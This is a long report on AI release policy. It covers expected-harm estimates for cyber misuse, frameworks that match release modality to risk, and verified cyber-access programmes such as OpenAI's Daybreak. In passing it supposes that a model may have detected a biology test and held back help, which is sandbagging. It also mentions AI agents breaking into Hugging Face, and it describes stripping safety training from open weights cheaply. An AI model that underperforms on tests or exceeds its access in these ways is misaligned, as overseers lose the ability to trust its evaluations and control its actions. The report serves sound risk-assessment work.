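Any restriction would therefore have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to 1.47% of what a public API gives them. For a stricter benchmark of $500 million, the limit is 0.74%. The safety filters in the example let through 58%, about 39 times the 1.47% limit. Verified access lets through 0.47% on average, which is below both limits.

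The scalar's formula adds leakage to the other factors instead of multiplying them by it, so better identity checks cannot reduce leakage's contribution. If people who had bought stolen accounts or obtained copied weights could do 1.5% of the harm possible under a public API, the model would fail the test even if the developer rejected every bad applicant.

### Who causes the harm

Verified access gives states 90 times as much exposure as it gives low-skill criminals, so how much it reduces harm in a domain depends on who would cause most of that harm. With the same model and admission procedure, verified access would reduce the $67.9 billion to $68 million if low-skill criminals caused all of it, but only to $6.1 billion, six times the benchmark, if states did.

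In the published table, states cause about 0.01% of the total harm. If their share rose to about 12%, with the total unchanged and the other tiers keeping their proportions to one another, the harm under verified access would exceed $1 billion, which is enough for verified access to fail.

Restricting access also changes which attackers matter most. Low-skill criminals cause 39% of the added harm under a public API but only 8% under verified access, while the share caused by organised intruders rises from 27% to 51%. A developer that already checks identities would probably gain more from detecting skilled intruders among its approved users than from making it even harder for amateurs to apply.

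An assessor can't rate the domain and the release modality separately and add up the scores, because how much an access control reduces risk depends on the type of misuse and who attempts it. Phishing and attacks on power grids both belong to cybersecurity, but identity checks would prevent much more of the phishing. In biology, the checks should work well against a lone novice with no institutional affiliation. They would do less against a trained scientist with a laboratory and a dangerous plan, because the people who pass a check on laboratory credentials are also the ones most able to do the physical work.

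The safety filters show the opposite pattern. The paper rates them as more effective against states (0.45) than against low-skill criminals (0.60), but gives no reason. Perhaps filters recognise advanced attacks more easily than phishing emails, which look like ordinary business letters. But skilled attackers are presumably better at getting past filters, so filters could just as well be less effective against states.

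### How wrong the scalars could be

The scalars are not based on measurements. The authors call them "uncited author priors and audit targets" and make strong claims only about the public API, where the total stays far above $1 billion even with the low estimate of cybercrime. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024, which the authors treat as a lower bound. Even if that were the whole cost of cybercrime, the same proportions would give $2.3 billion under a public API.

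The result for verified access is much weaker. If all its scalars were 3.2 times too low, the total would reach $1 billion, and an error of that size is quite possible because nobody has measured them. If only one scalar were wrong, the one for organised intruders would matter most, since an increase from 0.009 to 0.047, about fivefold, would bring the total to $1 billion. The scalar for low-skill criminals would have to rise 27-fold, from 0.001 to 0.027. Even then, verified access would prevent more than 97% of the harm they would do through a public API.

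The scalars for tiers 4 and 5 hardly affect the total, because the calculation assumes that AI adds almost nothing to what elite intruders and states can do. Even if verified access did nothing to stop these actors, the total would be only $0.55 billion. An assessor who doubts the assumption about AI should change the harm in those rows before arguing about their scalars.

The scalar of 2 for open weights is also questionable. It implies that hosting the model, with the developer's monitoring and bans, prevents half of the harm that publication would cause. If these controls stopped nine-tenths of that harm, the right scalar would be 10. If they stopped almost nothing, as testers reported of Kimi K3's safeguards against offensive cyber operations, it would be close to 1. The calculation also covers only one year, although harm from published weights can continue until defences improve or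 attackers move on to something better.

The scalar of about zero for internal use assumes that nobody steals the weights. If thieves published them, the harm would presumably match that of open weights, $135.8 billion a year. To keep the expected harm from such a theft under $0.01 billion a year, its annual chance would have to be below about 1 in 13,600. The paper gives no evidence that any company's security is that good. Verified access is also vulnerable to theft, and a chance of 1 in 200 a year would add enough expected harm to close the gap between $0.32 billion and $1 billion. These are worst-case figures for a theft, since a thief who kept the weights private would do less damage. The scalar also covers only misuse by people, so it would not count harm like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

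### What the total leaves out

The $1 billion threshold in California's law applies to a single incident, but the paper compares it with a year's total across all pathways. Most of that total comes from small crimes. In the phishing row, AI adds about 1.9 million successful attacks at $10,000 each, and these would not add up to a catastrophe under the law, however many there were.

Only two of the ten pathways have an average harm above $1 billion, and both are in tier 5. The paper's inputs imply that AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year under a public API, or one every 380 years. That rate is too reassuring, because some attacks through software suppliers would cost far more than their $500 million average, and the tier 5 success rates are also guesses. Still, someone in favour of public release could use the same table to argue that the model is nowhere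 near the legal standard, since the law addresses single billion-dollar disasters and not scattered losses, even if those total $67.9 billion. The authors acknowledge this mismatch and use the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference.

They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. Tiers 1 and 2 produce 73% of the total, and the authors believe, without citing a measurement, that defenders already use AI most against these kinds of attacks. They therefore test what happens if defensive AI cancels part of the added harm in those two tiers.

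| Added harm in tiers 1 and 2 that defenders cancel | Total under a public API |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All of it | $18.25 billion |

Every total remains far above $1 billion. But this test assumes defenders can only cancel harm that AI adds, when a good model could also help them prevent attacks that would have happened without AI. If wider access prevented about 14% of the original $500 billion, the benefit would outweigh all the added harm. Nobody knows whether it would, but a calculation that omits this possibility can't show that a public release does more harm than good.

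An omission on the other side makes the total too low. The published table credits AI only with extra attempts, and leaves the people who were already attacking no better off than before. For ransomware against large firms, the baseline is 50,000 attempts with a 50% success rate. If existing attackers also used the model and reached 60%, the formula would give

55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $132 billion − $100 billion = $32 billion

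The paper gives $12 billion for this row. The $32 billion is not in the paper but comes from putting the paper's inputs into its general formula. Making the same change to all six rows in tiers 1 to 3 would raise the public total to about $164 billion and the total for verified access to about $0.82 billion. The verified-access total would then cross the benchmark if its scalars were only about 20% too low. Assuming that every existing attacker would benefit fully is probably too pessimistic, but it's hard to see why none of them would benefit at all.

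The 60% success rate is doubtful because the simulated network had no defenders. The paper also estimates the success rate for the same kind of attack by multiplying probabilities across its stages, which gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. It does not reconcile the two figures. Using the lower one would reduce the public total to about $52 billion, which changes little because most of the harm comes from other sources.

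The last problem is that the estimate uses a world with no AI as its baseline. The paper reports that a model at the level of GPT-5.5 would cause $55.9 billion in harm on the same assumptions, and a model that never completed the simulated attack would still cause $49.9 billion. Most of the total therefore has little to do with the ability that made Mythos Preview worrying. If attackers already had GPT-5.5 through a public API, releasing Mythos Preview the same way would add $12 billion in harm, which is still well above the benchmark but less than a fifth of the headline figure.

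### Why biology has no figure

The paper applies the same method to biological weapons but doesn't produce an estimate. The formula would work the same way, with harm measured in casualties instead of dollars, but the paper has no values to put into it.

Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide figures for any of the three factors. Experts can still estimate the factors, but they can't check their estimates against past attacks the way cybersecurity experts can.

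A simple calculation shows how little such a figure would mean. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, as in the invented laboratory example earlier. With one attempt every ten years and 1,000 deaths per success, the model would add 0.15 expected deaths a year. With ten attempts a year and 10 million deaths per success, it would add 150,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of a million, although the model's effect on the chance of success is the same in both.

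There is also no biological test comparable to the simulated company network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds no test that covers the whole attack, that several organisations accept, and that strong models have not yet mastered. Tests of written knowledge cover only the early stages, and models already score near the maximum on them. On a harder test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but that test also covers only part of the work.

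Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The model might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

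The paper describes the evidence that would justify a threshold. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the ranges. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two, and if most of the gain came at the physical stages that now hold attackers back. Nobody has yet published such a set of estimates for biology.

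For automated AI research, the paper doesn't use expected harm as its measure, because the danger doesn't follow any one pathway. It proposes measuring how fast a company's models improve and requiring stronger safeguards if progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.5 by 43.6 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which is below the threshold. No exposure scalar applies, since a model can speed up research without being released outside the company.

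### Estimates from experts instead of guesses

The authors describe their figures as placeholders for estimates made with a more careful method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out that method in six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select tests that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how each level of ability would change each part, and combine the answers.

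The experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible results.

*Harmonizing* multiplies single figures, so its result does not show how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose that three independent factors each have a 90% range from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the 90% range for their product runs from about a seventh of the central figure to almost seven times as much. Applied to the $0.32 billion for verified access, these invented ranges would leave about a 16% chance that the true figure exceeds $1 billion.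 A developer would then have to decide whether a one-in-six chance of missing the target is acceptable.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. (*Harmonizing* cites this study as Barrett, after a co-author.) They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked only on ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different experts.

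The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The scalars in *Harmonizing* might vary just as much if a panel of experts estimated them, though nobody has tried.

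In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. The other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, showed a small decrease. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline data. The ransomware result conflicts with *Harmonizing*, which estimates that AI adds $12 billion to the harm from ransomware against large firms, but the older study covers weaker models and the decrease may come from the method.

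Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by using modified open weights, so their figures can't distinguish between forms of release. *Harmonizing* adds that distinction but lacks the expert input and ranges. Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches yet. Murray's team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and this applies even more to a calculation with less evidence behind it.

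### What the estimates are good for

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer limits on risk to capability thresholds in principle, because society cares about harm rather than test scores. But estimates of risk from AI are still so unreliable that they recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, then basing release decisions mainly on those thresholds, with the risk estimates as a secondary input.

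One of their reasons is that a company with a strict numerical limit has a motive to produce low estimates. In the cyber example, it could enter 0.009 for organised intruders under verified access where a critic would enter 0.05. The result is $0.32 billion with the company's figure and $1.05 billion with the critic's, and neither side has data to refute the other. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Exceeding a limit could also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

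The limit itself also involves a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They would allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits, but the $1 billion figure in the cyber example does not reflect the model's benefits.

*Harmonizing* follows their advice. Its lowest proposed threshold for cyber capability does not use the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete AISI's 32-step attack at least sometimes with a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, *Harmonizing* requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the chosen method, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in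 ten runs, it is about 0.25%. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one success, and it would need a higher cut-off, such as 5%, to exclude luck.

The calculation is more useful as a list of things to measure. A developer can't observe a scalar of 0.001, but it can test parts of it, for example by hiring people to apply for verified access with false identities. If it hired 300 such applicants and turned them all away, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar applicants get through, and 1% is the value of A that the paper assumes for low-skill criminals. The developer would learn much less about states from the same test, because they can send applicants with real identities and employers.

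## Frameworks that match the release modality to the level of risk

Most of the numbers in an expected-harm calculation are guesses, so several organisations have proposed frameworks that use broad categories instead. An assessor describes the model or the planned release, applies a rule, and gets a risk grade, a form of release or a list of safeguards. The frameworks generally recommend tighter control for more dangerous models, but their results for the same model can differ widely.

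### Grading risk by level of access

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published an early framework of this kind in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023). The framework compares seven levels of access across six kinds of risk. The levels start with a model that nobody outside the company can use. Next come a published technical paper, two kinds of hosted access, downloads for approved applicants, downloads for anyone, and publication of every component. The risks are malicious use, a race to the bottom among developers, unforeseen abilities, failure to comply with rules, loss of human control, and bias.

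The assessor enters only the level of access and reads off one of five grades for each risk, from relatively low to relatively high. For malicious use, the grade is low for a closed model or a technical paper, and low-medium for a hosted model that only answers queries. A fully open model gets the highest grade, as CyberScoop reported. The grades come from research, interviews, a survey and about six months of work with a group of experts, who used judgement where they lacked evidence.

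More access doesn't always mean a higher risk grade. Brammer grades the risk of a race to the bottom as medium for a technical paper but low for a hosted model, because rivals may learn from the paper where they can cut corners. In giving these grades, Brammer assumes that the winner of the race takes most of the market.

The matrix's main gap is that it doesn't take the model's capabilities as an input, so a hacking agent and a translation model get the same grades at the same level of access. The assessor has to judge how far a particular model differs from the "highly capable" models the experts had in mind. Brammer also leaves out benefits and the timing of a release, so a staged release over nine months gets the same grade as an immediate one. The matrix is still useful as a checklist, since a developer worried about misuse might otherwise overlook the other five risks.

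### Adding the model's capability

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. The developer enters a model's capability and type of release, and the guidance recommends practices based on both. The developer still has to judge which capability class the model belongs in.

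A later supplement, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), covers open models, whose original developer can't apply every safeguard itself. It lists 15 measures, based partly on a workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub. Ten prevent harm, two detect it and three respond to it. An organisation looks up its role, such as training, adapting or hosting the model or building applications on it, and finds the measures for which it is mainly responsible. Against fake intimate images, for example, the developer can screen the training data, the hosting site can remove models made to produce them, and social networks can limit their spread.

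This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish the weights. Staged release is one of the 15 measures, but Srikumar and colleagues give no rule for when to use it. They also accept that some measures are weak, such as licences that forbid harmful uses. They distinguish careless users, whom product safeguards can help, from people who deliberately remove the safeguards. Society may need to defend itself against the second group by means outside the model, such as better biosecurity.

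### Differential access

Most frameworks start from what attackers might do with a model. Under differential access, developers also consider what defenders could do with it, and try to shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, developed this strategy for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025).

*Asymmetry by Design* argues that restrictions rarely keep a capability from attackers permanently. Attackers can use open models slightly behind the best ones or steal a closed model, and states can build their own. A developer that withholds the capability from everyone may therefore leave defenders facing tools they have never used, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

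It proposes three approaches. Under Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities, the developer encourages wide use, possibly by publishing the weights. Under Manage Access, it gives different users different levels of access. Under Deny by Default, for the most dangerous capabilities, only a few selected defenders get access. The developer chooses between them in six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do in cybersecurity, including what others could add by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools.
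2. Set a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Assess possible defenders and select those who could best serve that goal.
4. Choose one of the three approaches, or combine parts of them.
5. Plan the organisational side, including policies and help for defenders who adopt the model.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, limits on capabilities and monitoring.

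For the first step, *Asymmetry by Design* recommends a scale from AISI. Level 0 means no cyber skill. Level 2 corresponds to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, level 3 to a practitioner with three to ten, and level 4 to an expert. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to states with moderate and large resources. A model's overall level is its highest score in any area, so a developer should treat a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as level 5.

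This rule is sensible for offensive skills, because one exceptional skill may be all an attacker lacks. It makes less sense for defensive skills because, taken literally, it would restrict a model that excels at detecting intrusions as much as one that excels at carrying them out.

In the third step, the developer rates defenders on maturity (how securely and quickly they could use the model) and criticality (how much others depend on them). "Keystone Defenders", such as Microsoft or a large cloud provider, rate highly on both. Security researchers are mature but less critical, and can find flaws on everyone's behalf. Small businesses usually rate low on both, so they get the ordinary version. In one example of tiered access, the most trusted defenders get nearly everything. Defenders in the next tier can use the model to write a program that proves a flaw is real, but can't get a detailed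 plan for attacking a named target.

Water utilities would be among the first to get access because many people depend on them, but many utilities would fail the proposed minimum security standards. *Asymmetry by Design* says they need extra support, and that developers can reach many such organisations through the companies that supply or protect them. Securing suppliers matters because one compromise can spread widely. In the SolarWinds attack, malicious code in one supplier's update reached about 18,000 organisations.

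A developer can also share a model's benefits without sharing the model. In one proposed scheme, the model's owner, perhaps a government, would use it to attack clients' networks at their request and report any flaws to them. This would suit a utility that could fix the flaws but couldn't keep the model secure.

The strategy has drawbacks. Vetting is slow, independent researchers may not qualify, and approved defenders become attractive targets for thieves. It also leaves an important judgement to the developer. *Asymmetry by Design* sets no cut-off scores between its three approaches, so two developers with level 4 models could reasonably choose differently.

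### Proposals for tiers and open weights

Several later proposals also reject the choice between fully open and fully closed, but they disagree about what should determine the tier.

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety. The assessor tests the model against specific threats, and the results determine how openly it is released. Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would clearly help science, approved researchers could download the weights, much as they now obtain health data from UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox without getting the files. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. They leave setting the thresholds to AI safety institutes and other experts.

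Letting approved researchers download a model is riskier than the comparison with health data suggests, because one leak makes the model available to everyone. If 500 approved researchers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers lose some of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

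Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers based on four measures: a model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of misuse or failure in its domain, and its intended use together with evidence of its safety. A model goes in the highest tier it reaches on any measure. Tier 1 is for models that help people learn about AI, which are suitable for release with open weights. Tier 2 is for models used in research and business, which would have open weights or controlled access depending on how strong they are. Tier 3 is for models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use and which would not be available for public download. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would define the tiers and oversee access.

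The rule can be too strict. It would put a modest model offered for airline operations in Tier 3 because aviation counts as a high-consequence domain, even if the model had no dangerous ability. Toh and Jain's case against open weights at the frontier is stronger. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, so testers of the original model learn little about the versions other people may run.

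The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, has the assessor judge where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the most dangerous altered version could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The release is too risky if the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The assessor then places the model in one of three zones: green for full release of the weights, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspending the release.

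Including society's defences improves a risk assessment, because the same model is less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. But open weights reach every country at once, and some will be much less prepared than others, so the assessor has to decide which countries' defences to count.

All these proposals require judging who might misuse the model, which developers often leave vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The assessor sets these before testing begins, as medical researchers set their analysis plan before a trial. This makes it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results.

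The choice matters because a reassuring result about the lone beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about the skilled, well-funded attackers in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The taxonomy only makes such differences clear, and the developer still makes the decision. It expressly leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to future work.

### Staged release as a rule for open weights

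Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a staged release that ended with open weights. In August 2026 the company, citing dual-use risks, first gave access to vetted security partners, then broadened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends this kind of release for the yellow zone. The developer can't enforce identity checks or output filters once the weights are published, so a yellow rating mostly means delaying publication. In the meantime, the developer can offer the model in other ways while it gathers evidence and defenders prepare.

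A quiet trial period is stronger evidence when misuse is normally frequent, as two invented rates illustrate. If a developer would normally notice two cases of cyber misuse a month, the chance of seeing none in three months by luck is only about 1 in 400, so three quiet months would be strong evidence that something had changed. If someone attempts a biological attack once every ten years on average, the chance of even one attempt in three months is about 2.5%, so a quiet trial would be very weak evidence. For biology, the developer therefore has to rely on tests.

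The value of a staged release also depends on the developer's willingness to stop. Under the framework, the developer decides how long each stage lasts and which findings would prevent the next one. If the developer doesn't set a stopping condition in advance, staging may only slow the release.

### Three models under five frameworks

The same three invented models make the differences easier to see. Their developers would all like to publish the weights.

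The first is a general assistant that is no better than existing open models on any test. It scores 3 on the cyber scale and submits its plans to a person for approval. The second is an agent that finds software flaws. It works for hours without supervision, scores 5 at finding flaws and 2 at everything else, and is well ahead of any open model. The third is a small biology model trained on pathogen data. It can predict how changes to a virus would affect its spread, but it has no cyber skills and little general ability.

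The table gives the most natural reading of each framework, though some of the rules allow others.

| Framework | General assistant | Flaw-finding agent | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brammer | Highest risk of malicious use if fully open, low-medium if hosted for queries | The same | The same |
| *Asymmetry by Design* | Promote Access, possibly with open weights | Deny by Default, with access for selected software makers and researchers | No result, because it covers only cybersecurity |
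| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights | Sandbox, or downloads for approved researchers | Sandbox, or downloads for approved researchers |
| Toh and Jain | Tier 2: open weights with licence terms, or controlled access | Tier 3: vetted organisations only, no public download | Tier 3: vetted organisations only, no public download |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Green: open weights | Yellow: partners first, weights perhaps later; red if it crosses a cyber red line | Probably red, though it covers only general-purpose models |

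The Partnership on AI's supplement has no row because it assigns tasks instead of choosing a form of release. Threat-actor profiling also has no row, but it would improve every row. The relevant attacker might be an impatient amateur with little money in the assistant's case, and would be a trained scientist with a laboratory and plenty of time in the biology model's.

### Why the answers differ

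The frameworks reach different conclusions about the assistant because they use different baselines. *Asymmetry by Design* favours wide access when open models already match a new one, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the added risk in such cases as minimal. Brammer's grades depend on the level of access, regardless of what else is available. Toh and Jain look at the model's own ability, so they might restrict the assistant even though this would prevent very little harm, since anyone could download an equivalent. Their approach does guard against many small steps adding up. The open-weight framework addresses this by asking developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

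Different baselines cause similar disagreements between real developers. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1 with few restrictions, although that model did better than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because a high general score doesn't mean a model is good at dangerous biology. Without a shared test, nobody could say whether Anthropic was too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

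For the flaw-finding agent, the frameworks differ mainly in whether they count benefits. Brammer's matrix doesn't count the flaws that defenders fix, so the agent's grades can only get worse as more people use it for attacks. *Asymmetry by Design* restricts the agent but still gives software makers access to it. Toh and Jain recognise the benefits of open weights, but none of their four measures includes those benefits. Their Tier 3 could still admit the same software makers, so in practice their framework and *Asymmetry by Design* might produce similar lists of users for different reasons.

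The frameworks differ more about what happens next. The open-weight framework would let the developer publish the agent's weights after defenders had fixed most of the flaws the agent can find. Toh and Jain would keep the weights private while the agent remained in Tier 3. Brammer's matrix can't represent this choice because it doesn't include timing. Publishing later seems reasonable if the agent mainly finds old flaws in existing software, but it would be much riskier if the agent kept finding new flaws as fast as companies wrote new code.

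The biology model shows why assessors need to score domains separately. Brammer gives the biology model and the assistant the same grades. *Asymmetry by Design* measures only cyber skills, and an assessor who carelessly applied its scale to the biology model would score it 0 and encourage everyone to use it. Toh and Jain do better because they name biological design as a high-consequence domain. The open-weight framework has red lines for biology but applies only to general-purpose models, so it could miss a specialised one.

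Even frameworks that recognise the danger disagree about whether to let approved researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues would consider it if the scientific benefit was clear, while Toh and Jain would give these researchers hosted or similarly controlled access. Hosted access seems the better choice for this model because most researchers need its predictions more than its weights, and a leak of the weights could not be undone.

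### Categories without measured boundaries

None of these frameworks sets measured limits for its middle category. Brammer's "medium risk" isn't tied to a probability or amount of harm. The open-weight framework compares the risk of a release with what society can absorb, but has no unit for either. It also recommends lighter measures for models "well below the frontier" but doesn't define how far below. Open models are about four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and assessors could disagree about whether that is far enough.

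Categories can also make very different steps look alike. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that, for cyber harm, moving from verified access to a filtered public API multiplies the harm by about 124, while moving from an unfiltered public API to open weights only doubles it. A colour-coded scale might show each step as a change of one shade. The figures are mostly guesses, but a developer deciding where to focus its effort needs to know whether a step is closer to doubling the harm or to multiplying it by more than a hundred.

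Letting the highest score decide the tier also makes it more likely that a model will be placed too high. Suppose a model belongs in Tier 2 on all four of Toh and Jain's measures, and assessors have a 10% chance of scoring each one a tier too high. If the errors are independent, the model has a 34% chance of ending up in Tier 3. That error rate may be acceptable for a model that could cause an epidemic, but it is high for an ordinary business tool.

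Defenders of broad categories can reply that numerical estimates are often worse. For biological attacks, reasonable-looking guesses about attempts and deaths produced risk estimates that differed by a factor of a million. A developer that reported one of these estimates would look more certain than one that said "high risk", but would know no more. Assessors can also use categories immediately, whereas measuring the numbers needed for an estimate might take years.

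This reply is convincing for the easy cases, because we can see without a precise boundary that the biology model calls for more caution than the assistant, and that open weights are harder to control than a hosted service. The reply is much less convincing for models in the middle, where developers disagree and have the most to gain from a favourable rating.

AISI's cyber scale suggests a partial remedy. Its levels are based on tasks that people with a known amount of experience can do, so two testers can check each other's scores. The scale measures skill rather than risk, so someone still has to decide which form of release suits each level. A developer could make that decision before testing and publish it, along with the results that would move the model up or down a category. The boundary would still be a judgement, but the developer couldn't change it later without others noticing.

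### Adoption and testing

Most of these frameworks are only proposals. Brammer calls the conclusions from IST's matrix preliminary. The Partnership on AI's supplement reports an "initial workshop consensus" and marks several responsibilities as needing more study. *Asymmetry by Design* invites others to apply its six-step process to their own problems. Several companies now follow the same idea by giving vetted defenders better access to cyber models, but they may not have used that process. The threat-actor taxonomy began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, and Toh and Jain's tiers would need public bodies to run them.

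The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is closest to practice because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes leading open models. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 before the framework came out, so the model's staged release illustrates the recommended practice but does not test the framework. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release, though the framework allows a release to be suspended.

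Researchers have tested at least one related set of guidance on real models. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend controls including staged release and structured access, and tell developers to update their risk assessment before each major decision to proceed. In a separate document, they applied a draft of the guidance retrospectively to foundation models. This kind of test can show whether people can follow the guidance, but not whether following it would have prevented harm.

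Nobody seems to have tested whether different assessors reach the same answer with any of these frameworks. A fairly inexpensive test could give several teams the same evidence about a model, without its name or its developer's, and have each team choose a form of release independently. If half of them chose open weights and half chose verified access, the result would depend more on the assessor than on the framework.

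## Giving different users different access to the same capability

A developer that hosts its model can refuse a request from one customer and carry out the same request for another. It can also give one customer different access in different domains. For example, a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own networks, may need help writing an exploit but doesn't need help with a biological virus.

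A developer can vary access by training a version of the model that refuses less, or by loosening its classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. It can also ask for more proof of who the user is and monitor what they do more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic now do all of this for cybersecurity, so their programmes provide the best evidence so far on verified access.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

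OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security work, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

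OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with looser classifiers. A smaller group, initially defenders of critical infrastructure, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the fewest requests and came with stricter checks.

OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declines if asked to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service.

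A request to attack a website looks much the same whether or not the owner has agreed to the attack, so at the top level of access, OpenAI depends on having vetted the user properly and noticing misuse afterwards.

OpenAI is less likely to notice misuse when it can't see the requests. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't store what they send, and others use the models through another company's platform. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the permissive models in these cases.

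Thieves could also take over an approved account. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), all individual accounts in the programme had to adopt hardware security keys from September. These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they can't stop an approved user who is dishonest.

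### What Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra changed

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative. It combines the models with a tool that searches a company's code for flaws and checks which ones attackers could use (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths*, 2026). Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, under the name Daybreak Access, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the classifiers that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws.

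OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

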